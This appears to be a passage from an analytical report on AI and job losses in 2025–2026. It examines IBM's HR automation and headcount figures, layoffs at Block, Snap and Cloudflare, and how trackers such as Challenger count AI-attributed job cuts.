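According to the German article *75 % weniger HR-Tickets* (2026), IBM also says it now has three-quarters fewer HR tickets (requests for help) than in 2016. IBM first had to tidy up its processes and decide what the AI was allowed to do. Today's AI agents arrived well after 2016, so they can't account for the whole decline. IBM was also much larger in 2016, and a smaller workforce sends fewer requests.

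The 94% and the 75% are compatible because the first figure covers only routine tasks. Suppose an HR department receives 100 requests a day, 80 of them routine. The software completes about 75 of the routine requests (94% of 80), which leaves about 25 of the original 100 for people, a 75% reduction.

The staff would still save much less than three-quarters of their time. If a routine request takes five minutes and any other request takes an hour, the daily workload changes as follows:

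Before: 80 × 5 minutes + 20 × 60 minutes = 1,600 minutes

After: 5 × 5 minutes + 20 × 60 minutes = 1,225 minutes

In this example, the software saves only 23% of the department's time because the requests it can't complete take longer to handle. That may help explain why IBM replaced only a few hundred people even though it automated nearly all of its routine HR tasks.

### Where the figure of 8,000 came from

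Several reports give a much higher number. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* says IBM laid off around 8,000 people in 2023, most of them in human resources, as it introduced AskHR. It cites Krishna's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, but he spoke of a couple of hundred in that interview.

The figure of 8,000 is almost certainly IBM's 2023 forecast of 7,800, rounded up and misreported as a layoff. The forecast covered five years and all back-office departments, and IBM expected to make part of the reduction without dismissing anyone. A cut of 8,000 is also implausible for HR alone, because it could easily exceed the whole department. Companies commonly employ one or two HR staff for every 100 employees, or about 3,000 to 6,000 people at IBM's size.

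Krishna's figure is more believable partly because a higher one would have been better advertising for IBM's AI products. IBM tests these products on itself before selling them to clients, an approach it calls "Client Zero".

Even the few hundred job reductions may not all have been layoffs, since some employees may have moved to other jobs or left on their own. Shibu describes them as layoffs, but in the Slashdot extract Krishna talks about the work that AI took over and doesn't say what happened to the people. IBM also did not say when the reductions took place, according to SHRM, the professional association for HR managers. IBM's HR department is still one of the better-documented cases of replacement, because the company can name the system, the tasks it does and the share it completes.

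### Jobs eliminated and jobs never filled

A company can eliminate a job that somebody holds, so that person has to move or leave, or it can leave a vacancy unfilled when it would normally have hired someone. Layoff trackers usually don't count these unfilled jobs, but the applicants who would have got them have to look elsewhere.

Attrition alone can shrink a department. Suppose a finance department has 1,000 employees and a tenth leave each year. Its managers expect AI to take over some of the work, so they hire only three people for every ten who leave.

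| Year | Staff at start | Leave | Hired | Laid off | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 930 |
| 2 | 930 | 93 | 28 | 0 | 865 |
| 3 | 865 | 87 | 26 | 0 | 804 |
| 4 | 804 | 80 | 24 | 0 | 748 |
| 5 | 748 | 75 | 22 | 0 | 695 |

The department loses 305 jobs in five years without any layoffs. That is about 30%, the reduction Krishna forecast for IBM's back office. If the managers had replaced everyone who left, they would have hired 500 people instead of 130. The people who lose out are therefore the 370 applicants who aren't hired, and they will probably never know that AI played a part.

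IBM's back office could have lost several thousand jobs in this way since 2023, although Krishna mentioned only a few hundred people whose work AI had replaced. No published data confirms the higher number.

An employer that slows hiring pays no severance and can start hiring again if the AI works less well than expected. However, it can't choose who leaves, so it may lose its best accountants while the people whose tasks it has automated stay. It also stops training newcomers, and, as at Amazon, the remaining staff may simply have to do more.

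### Total headcount has fallen since 2022

Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that IBM's "total employment has actually gone up" because AI freed money for other areas, and that the company had hired more programmers and salespeople. IBM's year-end figures contradict his claim about total employment. The table uses IBM's *Data and Policies* for 2023 to 2025 and Stock Analysis' *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM)* for 2022.

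| End of year | Employees | Change in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 288,300 | +6,200 |
| 2023 | 282,200 | −6,100 |
| 2024 | 270,300 | −11,900 |
| 2025 | 264,300 | −6,000 |

When Krishna spoke in May 2025, IBM's latest annual headcount was 18,000 lower than at the end of 2022. He may have meant a narrower group, such as employees in certain countries or departments, but the claim is wrong for IBM as a whole. Shibu repeats the claim in the same article that gives the 2024 headcount. People Matters goes further, saying that IBM hired as many people as it had laid off.

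At the end of 2025, IBM had 24,000 fewer employees than three years earlier, a fall of 8%. Its own temporary and part-time staff also fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from the equivalent of 14,400 full-time employees to 13,800, so they did not make up for the decline. Even if all 7,800 back-office jobs in Krishna's forecast had already gone, they would account for only about a third of it.

IBM reported free cash flow of $14.7 billion in its *2025 Annual Report*, the highest in over a decade, and revenue growth of 6% after adjusting for exchange rates. It therefore doesn't share Oracle's need for money to build data centres, which makes it a cleaner test of how automation affects office jobs.

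IBM also reports about $4.5 billion in productivity savings since the start of 2023. It says AI-driven automation in HR, finance, sales operations and IT contributed to its productivity gains. Its finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, expects the savings to reach $5.5 billion in 2026 and says they give IBM room to invest in growth (Knight, 2026, *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy*).

The HR jobs can explain very little of this. Suppose that IBM had replaced 500 HR employees at the start of 2023 and that each had cost $200,000 a year, both generous assumptions:

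500 × $200,000 × 3 years = $300 million

That is less than 7% of $4.5 billion. The rest must have come from other departments or from savings unrelated to staff, and IBM doesn't say how much of it came from AI.

### The cuts of late 2025 and the end of visa sponsorship

On 4 November 2025, IBM said it would cut "a low single-digit percentage" of its global workforce before the end of the year, but did not give a number. A cut of 1% to 3% would be about 2,700 to 8,100 people. Some employees had 30 days to find another job inside IBM or leave with a few months' severance, according to Entrepreneur's *IBM Is Laying Off Thousands of Employees as Its AI Business Surges*.

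This cut doesn't look like the back-office automation Krishna had forecast. CRN's *Architects, Engineers Among The IBM Employees Targeted In Latest Layoffs* reported that the employees who said they had lost their jobs included architects and engineers. IBM said it routinely reviewed whether its staff had the right skills for its clients and "at times" rebalanced its workforce. Tech.co's *IBM Lays Off Thousands Globally Amid Fourth-Quarter AI Push* noted that IBM did not give AI as a reason. Bloomberg Government's *IBM to Cut Thousands of Roles in Focus on Software Growth* (2025) linked the cut to IBM's shift towards faster-growing software and services, which would make it a reorganisation much like Cisco's.

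IBM's headcount fell by 6,000 in 2025, but the workforce of its existing business shrank by more than that. The company completed ten acquisitions that year, including the software maker HashiCorp, and any employees who joined through them would have raised the total.

In November 2026, IBM took another step to reduce its American consulting staff by ending sponsorship for most IBM Consulting roles. This covered both H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled foreign workers, and green cards, which allow people to stay permanently. Affected employees could work for IBM abroad or leave at the end of the year, according to Gooding's *Green card, H-1B visa update* (2026). They had three weeks to choose, and those who left would receive three months' severance. Free Press Journal's *IBM Ends US Visa & Green Card Sponsorship For Most Consulting Roles* counted 1,278 consulting vacancies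 overseas, 1,125 of them in India.

IBM has not said how many people this affects. Its H-1B approvals fell from 2,045 to 1,611 in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *IBM To End Immigration Sponsorship For Most Roles*, but the approvals may include people outside consulting. A spokesperson told Gooding that IBM's use of the visas had been declining for years and that "skill availability and client need have evolved". AI could be part of that change, but IBM did not mention it, and the Trump administration was tightening the visa rules at the time. Consulting revenue was also flat in 2025. An employee who moves to India still counts in IBM's worldwide headcount, so an American job can disappear without reducing the total.

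### Tripling entry-level hiring

*IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real* (Fore, 2025) reported that Krishna promised to hire more graduates only days before IBM announced the November 2025 layoffs. In February 2026, Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said the company would triple its US entry-level hiring that year, although AI seemed to be reducing demand for young workers elsewhere. *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* (Constantz) reported that the increase would be "across the board".

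LaMoreaux said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to rewrite them, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Junior software developers now spend less time writing code and more time with clients. New HR employees step in when chatbots fall short, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*. These HR jobs exist partly because the automation is incomplete, which is a reason not to treat every job that AskHR replaced as a permanent reduction.

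Her other reason is that a company that stops hiring beginners saves money at first, but a few years later has too few people ready for mid-level jobs and must recruit them from competitors. LaMoreaux told an audience that the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring in this environment", Fortune (2026) reported. This is an argument against prolonging a hiring pause like the one IBM announced in 2023, at least for beginners.

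In June, IBM said it was still carrying out its plan to triple entry-level hiring, according to Fortune (2026). But it has declined to say how many people it means to hire, and tripling could be a small change if it hired few beginners before. IBM's workforce shrank by 6,000 in 2025. An increase from 300 to 900 hires would offset about a tenth of that decline, while an increase from 3,000 to 9,000 would offset all of it.

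More junior hiring also doesn't guarantee a larger workforce. When IBM announced the 2025 layoffs, it expected its US headcount to stay flat that year. If headcount stays flat again in 2026, each additional junior hire will replace someone who leaves. IBM could then report a large increase in graduate hiring while employing no more US workers than before, and probably paying them less on average.

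## Block, Snap and Cloudflare: cuts announced as the result of AI

At IBM, Krishna credited AI with doing the work of a few hundred people. In the first half of 2026, three smaller companies attributed whole rounds of layoffs to AI. Block announced more than 4,000 job cuts on 26 February. Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, announced about 1,000 on 15 April, and Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, announced about 1,100 in May. Block's claim is the easiest to check because the company has since published figures on how much code its engineers produce.

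### Block's letter and its earlier job cuts

Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, wrote in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He argued that AI tools had changed how to run a company, and that a much smaller team using Block's own tools could "do more and do it better". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

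Dorsey wrote that Block was already seeing this internally, but he gave no figure for how much work AI was doing. One of the four things he said Block would now concentrate on building was "an intelligence model to fully orchestrate the company's operations". Block was therefore laying people off before it had built the system meant to run the smaller company, so the decision was based at least partly on what it expected AI to do later.

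Block had also been cutting jobs for two years. It had grown to 13,000 employees by late 2023, and Dorsey admitted that its growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Block laid off about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. After the February 2026 announcement, Dorsey told a critic on X that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because Square and Cash App had separate structures, according to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*.

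Another round of job cuts was already under way when Dorsey wrote the letter. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported on 7 February that up to 10% of Block's staff, or about 1,000 people, could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. Dorsey announced 4,000 cuts less than three weeks later. If that total includes the people cut in the reviews, Block would probably have made some of the February cuts regardless of its views on AI.

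Still, over-hiring doesn't easily explain the size of the cut. Block had already lost nearly 3,000 employees from its peak in a little over two years, and at that pace it would have needed about three more years to lose another 4,000. Dorsey's preferred measure of efficiency also suggests that Block had outgrown much of its pandemic hiring. He set a target of more than $2 million of gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) per employee and called this four times the level before the pandemic, which must therefore have been about $500,000. In 2025 the figure was already twice that:

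$10.36 billion ÷ 10,000 employees = about $1.0 million

Inflation and the growth of Cash App's lending account for some of the increase. The target itself reveals little about AI, because Block could expect to reach it just by making the cuts and meeting its February forecast for 2026:

$12.20 billion ÷ 6,000 employees = about $2.0 million

Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the day after the announcement, Kurtenbach (2026) reported. The stock had been lagging for some time, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), so Dorsey had good reason to present the layoffs as a bet on AI instead of as another correction.

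### More code from fewer engineers

In May, Block supplied some of the missing evidence in a shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April, each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to the company's working code as in January. AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes. One of these tools, Builderbot, made 15% of the changes, and people only decided whether to release them.

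An average per engineer can rise simply because a company dismisses the people who write the least code. Suppose Block cut 40% of its engineers and that they had contributed nothing at all. The average for the remaining 60% would then rise to 1.67 times its old level (1 ÷ 0.6), well short of 2.5. The engineers who stayed must have been producing more. If Block did cut 40% of them, the total number of changes still went up by half:

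60% of the engineers × 2.5 = 150% of the January total

A smaller cut among engineers would mean a bigger increase. The count of code changes is much better evidence than the February letter, but it can exaggerate what customers get. At Meta, code changes grew about six times as fast as new or improved features. AI agents may also split their work into smaller pieces than people do, which would inflate Block's count.

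The extra code doesn't seem to have made Block's systems less reliable. The rate of incidents after a code change was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. Almost two-thirds of that quarter came before the layoffs, and Block attributes part of the drop to a wider effort on reliability, so the smaller workforce can't explain much of it. But the company reported further improvement in the two months after the cuts, whereas major incidents at Meta rose 40%.

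Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) states that AI agents "helped write and review nearly all" of the code changes in June. An agent could have helped by finishing a line or by writing the whole change, so the 15% figure from April is more informative.

It is less clear that the people Block dismissed had been writing code. The company's spending on product development fell 11% from a year earlier to $636 million in the third quarter, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is a drop of about $79 million a quarter:

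$79 million × 4 = about $315 million a year

Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, so the drop equals only 35% to 39% of the savings. Engineers may account for a larger share, because Block may be spending more on AI computing and the department's costs might otherwise have grown. Even so, much of the savings probably came from cutting people in other jobs, and the coding figures can't show whether AI took over their work.

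Some of those who left had been working on AI. Fortune described a woman whom Block had hired to build AI and dismissed within weeks. Meanwhile, Block expanded the field sales team that signs up shops and restaurants for Square.

### Block's results and the second round of cuts

The next table shows Block's results before and after the layoffs. Adjusted operating income leaves out restructuring and some other costs.

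| Quarter | Gross profit | Change from a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.66 billion | +18% | $480 million |
| October–December 2025 | $2.87 billion | +24% | $588 million |
| January–March 2026 | $2.91 billion | +27% | $728 million |
| April–June 2026 | $3.17 billion | +25% | $864 million |
| July–September 2026 | $3.24 billion | +22% | $923 million |

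A payments company can earn money from its existing products long after it dismisses people who built them, so Block's third-quarter figures are weak evidence for 商傳媒's view that AI is doing the dismissed employees' work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

Block's accounts mostly support this explanation. Gross profit in the third quarter was about $580 million higher than a year earlier. It doesn't include losses on loans and transactions, which rose by about $240 million to $602 million, as Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, reported. Growth after these losses therefore added about $340 million:

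$580 million − $240 million = $340 million

Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, so lower costs elsewhere contributed only about $100 million. The layoffs should be saving $200 million to $225 million a quarter, but increases in other costs seem to have offset about half of that.

Block had recorded $495 million of restructuring charges by the end of September, or about $124,000 for each of the 4,000 people it cut. The savings from the cuts would cover that cost in around seven months.

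Block's new products are better evidence than its profit that it kept up its output. In the second quarter, it launched a mobile-phone plan, tap-to-pay tags and payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. It launched an AI voice model in October. Block must have started work on some of these before February, so its 2027 launches will be a harder test of the smaller workforce.

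Losses on loans and transactions rose 66%, while new consumer lending grew 40%, which could be an early sign of trouble. Lending to riskier customers could explain the difference, but Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Shaju and Srivastava that repayment of Cash App's short-term loans was strong. A day after publishing these results, Block told some employees in risk operations and customer operations that it was eliminating their jobs, but did not disclose how many. According to Baller Alert, an entertainment site summarising a Business Insider report, the internal notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not refer specifically to AI.

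In February, Dorsey defended making a single deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". The November cuts weaken that argument, but they also suggest that Block didn't think it had already cut too many people in those departments, or it would have been rehiring. AI more plausibly replaced the workers cut in November than those cut in February, because it can often answer routine customer questions. If so, AI had not yet taken over that work when Dorsey wrote his letter.

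Dorsey has also given an explanation that relies less on AI. He said he dismissed the 4,000 because the chain of command slowed the flow of information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news report from 5 December. Jassy made a similar complaint about layers at Amazon. Dorsey had already mentioned "smaller and flatter teams" in February, so he hasn't changed his story, but a company can remove managers without any AI, as Meta did in 2023.

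Block also has a commercial incentive to attribute its cuts to AI. In the autumn it began offering its internal AI tools to other companies under the name Builderlab, and it expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026. Appearing to run well with 40% fewer people helps Block promote those tools. Amazon and Microsoft have a similar incentive, but both denied that AI had replaced the people they cut.

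### Snap's 65% of new code

In a memo, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, attributed its layoffs to "rapid advancements" in AI, which he said would reduce repetitive work and allow small teams to move faster. He also gave a financial reason, writing that Snap was "pivoting towards profitable growth" and would cut its annual costs by more than $500 million, according to TheWrap's *Snap to Lay Off 1,000 Employees* (2026).

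TheWrap and TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026) both equate the 1,000 people with 16% of the workforce, but the memo, which thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) reproduces, refers to about 1,000 people *including* 16% of full-time employees. Snap had 5,261 full-time employees in December 2025:

5,261 × 16% = about 840

The other 160 or so were presumably part-time staff or contractors. Snap also closed more than 300 vacancies. Even with those included, the savings of $500 million come to about $385,000 per job, far more than the $200,000 to $225,000 at Block. Snap's figure probably also includes savings from projects it was dropping, since Spiegel wrote of "tough choices" about which investments to keep.

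Snap's evidence for AI is a figure in a regulatory filing, where it said AI generates at least 65% of its new code. If Snap's engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, as in the Microsoft example, the calculation is:

Time saved if nobody checks the code: 40% × 65% = 26%

Extra work each engineer could then do: 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35, or 35% more

Extra work needed after a 16% cut: 1 ÷ 0.84 = 1.19, or 19% more

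AI would easily cover the loss in this case. But if checking takes half the time saved, each engineer can do only 15% more, and the team falls slightly behind. Snap's figure is therefore consistent with AI replacing engineers there but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't apply to the other people who lost their jobs.

Snap announced a deeper cut, unrelated to AI, in August 2022. It said it would dismiss 20% of its staff after advertisers reduced their spending, and it stopped or scaled back projects that didn't bring in users or sales (Fortune, 2022). Its shares had fallen 79% that year. The 2026 plan looks rather similar, with its emphasis on profit and on choosing between investments.

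### Cloudflare kept its engineers

Cloudflare's layoffs covered about 20% of its workforce. Its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, denied that they were trying to save money. They wrote that the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in recent months and that the company had to redesign itself for AI agents, according to ITPro's *‘Today’s actions are not a cost-cutting exercise’*.

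The severance terms partly support Cloudflare's denial. Employees laid off in May would receive their full base pay until the end of 2026, according to The American Bazaar (2026), so the company would save little on salaries before 2027. A company that needed cash quickly would have offered less. From January 2027, however, Cloudflare can save the salaries of a fifth of its staff.

An increase of 600% means that employees used AI seven times as much as before, but heavy use is poor evidence that AI does anyone's job, as Amazon warned its engineers in September. Prince has claimed much more than that. ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app's *AI Delivers Extreme Productivity, Obsoleting Support Roles*, an anonymous summary of his remarks, has him describing teams that became two, ten or even 100 times as productive. Cloudflare needed far less to make up for the layoffs:

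1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, or 25% more work from each remaining employee

If productivity had doubled across the company, half the staff could have done the same work. The larger multiples can only apply to particular tasks or teams.

Cloudflare's best evidence also mostly concerns employees it kept. According to the summary, the whole research and development team codes with the company's AI tools, and AI agents review all the AI-generated code that it releases. Prince said that the company had kept the "builders", such as engineers (Fortune, 2026). The people he dismissed were more often in supporting jobs, which he considers less necessary when everyone else works with AI.

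For those jobs, the summary mentions only that teams in human resources, finance and marketing run thousands of AI agent sessions a day. In a company of about 5,500 people, that could be as little as one session per employee. Some sessions may replace hours of work, but the session count doesn't measure how much. If Cloudflare's engineers need less help, the company may well need fewer support staff, and AI would then have removed the jobs without doing the same work. The investor Marc Andreessen offers the simpler explanation that large companies have far too many employees anyway and can now use AI as an excuse to cut them.

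### What AI could do in software work in 2026

By the middle of 2026, AI made it possible for a few engineers to do some very large programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days.

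GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000. If that whole team had been ten engineers at $300,000 a year each, it would have cost $3 million to $6 million. The AI cost 2% to 4% of that, excluding the salaries of the people who supervised it.

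These examples make Dorsey's claim about smaller teams much more believable for programming. However, rewriting suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one has to do and engineers can compare the two. Block's staff have no such reference when deciding which new feature shopkeepers would pay for. Both accounts also appeared after the layoffs at Block, Snap and Cloudflare, by which time coding agents had improved. Block's April figures suggest that its agents were already useful that month, though its executives decided on the cuts with less evidence than they would have had in July.

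AI did less well at a wider range of office work, even late in the year. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Someone still has to find and correct the mistakes, so an average of 82% doesn't mean that an employer could dismiss four people out of five.

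Epoch AI's tasks come from a research organisation, so they are only a rough guide to jobs at a payments company or a social network. They probably resemble a financial analyst's work at Cloudflare more closely than translating code does. In research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in any job that is mostly checking.

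## Whether AI was the cause or the stated reason

Block, Snap and Cloudflare named AI when they announced their layoffs, and the most widely quoted figures on AI and jobs are totals of the cuts in such announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts a job cut as AI-attributed when the employer names AI as a reason. Employers in all industries had announced 142,393 such cuts by the end of November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That is 21% of all cuts announced in the year, compared with about 5% in the same months of 2025.

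Challenger records the reasons companies give for job cuts but doesn't verify the causes, according to the article. Its total for cuts attributed to AI therefore includes those that companies wrongly blame on AI and omits those where companies replaced people with AI without saying so.

### How often employers cited AI in 2026

The next table covers all industries. The March figure comes from the news feed in Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, April's from CBS News and May's from CME Group. Some of the other figures are differences between running totals, including the end-of-July total in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Two rows each combine two months because the running totals don't separate them.

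| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| February and June | 18,709 | 94,156 | 20% |
| **First half** | **101,743** | **443,604** | **23%** |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
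| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Employers cited AI for 97% fewer job cuts in October than in May, then for almost 17 times as many in November as in October. Bramwell (2026) reported in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* that total layoffs were the lowest for that month since 2023. That explains only part of the drop, because employers would have cited AI for about 10,000 of October's cuts if they had cited it for the same share as in the first half of the year, 23%.

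These swings mostly reflect which large employers announced cuts in a given month and how they explained them. They can't be measuring how much work AI was taking over, because AI systems didn't get worse between May and October. The count swung similarly a year earlier. Employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts in October 2025, almost two-thirds of the AI-attributed total for the year to that point, according to Fortune (2025). The number fell to 6,280 in November, Blumenfeld reported, and the annual total leaves only 142 for December.

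The wording of a single company letter can greatly change the number of job cuts attributed to AI. Amazon's head of human resources mentioned AI when she announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025, but not when she announced another 16,000 in January 2026. Challenger attributed only 7,624 cuts nationwide to AI that January, so it must have put more than half of Amazon's 16,000, and probably all of them, under other reasons. It plausibly put the October cuts under AI, given the size of that month's total. If so, it classified two rounds of the same programme differently because Amazon had changed its wording.

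November's increase may also come largely from one employer. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts that month, so at least two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030. Ohio's total rose from 1,380 cuts a year earlier to 15,790, according to Blumenfeld. If Procter & Gamble accounts for most of that total, and Challenger put the whole plan under AI, it could account for up to three-quarters of November's AI-attributed cuts. Because the plan runs to 2030, most of those jobs would still have existed when Challenger counted them.

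The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Andy Challenger said that employers like these were connecting AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". Many of the November cuts attributed to AI are therefore better described as anticipating automation than as replacing workers with AI.

Employers often give several reasons for job cuts, but Challenger seems to count each cut only once. In November, it attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions and 20,992 to AI, and Human Resources Director adds these together to get 61% of the month's total. If so, Challenger must choose one reason or split the cuts when a company names both AI and weak sales. Either choice can move thousands of jobs from one category to another.

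A company may also cite AI only after its layoffs have been counted. Oracle told shareholders in a June filing that AI had contributed to workforce reductions, but its largest known round of layoffs had taken place in March. Challenger could not have used the filing to classify those cuts unless it revised its earlier entry.

The number of jobs that AI has eliminated could therefore be higher or lower than the AI-attributed total. The total is more useful as a record of how willing employers are to mention AI, and even for that purpose the annual figures are much more informative than the monthly ones.

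### Why TradingPlatforms links more than half of technology cuts to AI

TradingPlatforms, which tracks technology layoffs worldwide, linked 90,065 (56%) of the 160,377 cuts it had counted by late July to AI. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that the figure covers AI restructuring, automation and "strategic AI pivots". It can therefore include companies that replaced no one with AI but changed their products or spending because of it and cut jobs at about the same time.

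The definition of AI-linked job cuts covers both claims that automation replaced workers and cuts made to fund AI or reorganise around it. Uber explicitly connected the 560 jobs it cut in July to automating customer operations, while Pinterest cut 675 in January to redirect resources towards AI.

TradingPlatforms also seems to attribute all of a company's layoffs to AI instead of assessing individual jobs. Its AI-linked figure for Oracle, 25,754, matches the total it gave in early July for all of Oracle's layoffs. Its figure for Meta, 10,400, matches Dayanand's count of every role Meta cut in the first half, including those in virtual reality. Together with Amazon and Cognizant, these two companies account for about three-quarters of the AI-linked cuts. The table shows how the 56% changes if their cuts don't count as AI-linked but remain in the overall total.

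| Cuts counted as AI-linked | Number | Share of all 160,377 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| TradingPlatforms' full list | 90,065 | 56% |
| Without Amazon (17,094) | 72,971 | 45% |
| Also without Oracle (25,754) | 47,217 | 29% |
| Also without Cognizant (15,000) and Meta (10,400) | 21,817 | 14% |

Excluding Amazon alone, whose chief executive denied that AI was behind its layoffs, brings the share below half. The bottom row is too strict, since AI clearly influenced Meta's cuts and, by Oracle's own account, some of Oracle's. But the share ranges from 14% to 56% for the same list of layoffs, so the headline figure depends mainly on a few classification decisions.

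Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at TradingPlatforms, was more cautious than the headline, saying that many of the year's layoffs were "the result of strategic business decisions" and not a direct consequence of AI replacing people. In her view, many companies are using the shift to AI to speed up cost-cutting and remove management layers, while moving money into AI infrastructure. The 56% is a reasonable estimate of the share of technology cuts made at companies that were changing direction because of AI, but it is weak evidence of how many of those workers AI replaced.

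### The case that companies are blaming AI for other problems

Enrico Moretti argues that AI washing lets executives who hired too many people in the 2021 boom avoid blame. Layoffs draw attention to that mistake, but they look like good management if the executives say AI has made the company more efficient. Moretti called this "an easy way out", according to PYMNTS.

The October figures give his argument some indirect support. If companies cited AI only when it had taken over the work, AI-attributed cuts should rise fairly steadily as AI improves and more employers adopt it. A 97% drop followed by a recovery within a month looks more like the result of a few executives' choices. But single large announcements would cause some jumps even if every employer were honest.

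A claim about AI is also hard for outsiders to disprove. Investors can check whether sales fell, because the company has to publish its sales figures, but they can't easily check whether a chatbot now does the work of 300 support staff. A statement that AI makes smaller teams possible is even harder to test, because it doesn't identify any particular work.

But over-hiring and AI can both be true, and then the question is how much of the layoff each explains. Suppose a company needs 1,000 people but employs 1,100 because it hired too many in the pandemic. It introduces AI tools and finds that it can manage with 950, so it lays off 150:

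1,100 − 1,000 = 100 cuts because of over-hiring

1,000 − 950 = 50 cuts because of AI

Suppose a company cuts 150 jobs, 50 of them because of AI. Challenger will attribute all 150 to AI if the chief executive mentions only AI, and none if the chief executive mentions only restructuring. Exaggerating AI's role is probably more common than inventing it, because most large technology companies both hired heavily in the boom and now use AI widely.

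### Whether investors reward companies for citing AI

Companies have more reason to engage in AI washing if it raises their share price. Block's shares jumped more than 20% after Dorsey announced a smaller, AI-based company. But such gains don't seem to last. *AI Investment Is Reshaping Where Companies Hire* (Morris, 2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, reports that companies that cited AI alongside layoffs have generally failed to outperform afterwards.

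A company's shares *outperform* when they do better than a benchmark, such as an index of similar companies. The comparison matters because a rising market lifts most shares. Suppose a software company cites AI in a layoff announcement, and its shares rise 4% over the next month while the index rises 6%. The company has underperformed by two percentage points, even though its shareholders made money.

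Morris's finding is compatible with Block's jump, since shares can rise on the first day and then lag for months. The finding doesn't show that citing AI harms a company. Businesses that cut a large part of their staff often have problems already, and their later performance could reflect those problems rather than how they explained the layoffs. Block's shares, for example, had been lagging before its announcement.

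A better test of whether investors reward companies for citing AI would compare those that cited it with those that didn't but cut a similar share of their staff. It would also have to exclude announcements that came with other news, such as Cisco's unexpectedly high sales forecast or Allbirds' switch from shoes to AI.

The weak returns also don't show what motivated the executives, because a chief executive who hopes to impress investors has a motive for AI washing even if the attempt fails. The finding mainly weakens the idea that companies have found a reliable way to raise their share price.

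### The case that companies mean what they say

Executives who only want an excuse for job cuts have safer ones than AI. Saying that software has made workers unnecessary can frighten the remaining staff, whose help the company needs to make the software work. It also attracts bad publicity and the attention of lawmakers, several of whom have proposed bills in response. Blaming "market and economic conditions" is much less risky, and in November this was the most commonly stated reason for job cuts for the third month in a row.

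Employers gave reasons other than AI for 79% of the job cuts they announced between January and November, and for 97% of those in October. This is evidence against a general habit of AI washing, or blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, because employers with that habit would probably cite AI more often. Some companies could still be doing it.

Oracle said that AI had contributed to its job cuts, though it gave no number. The statement is also hard to dismiss as publicity, because it appears among the risks in the company's annual report, where it would do little to impress investors.

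The denials from Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI tools, are also evidence that technology companies don't always exaggerate AI's role. They don't make Block or Snap more believable, however, because those companies were in a different position. Block was trying to win back investors, while Amazon's quarterly profits were already very large.

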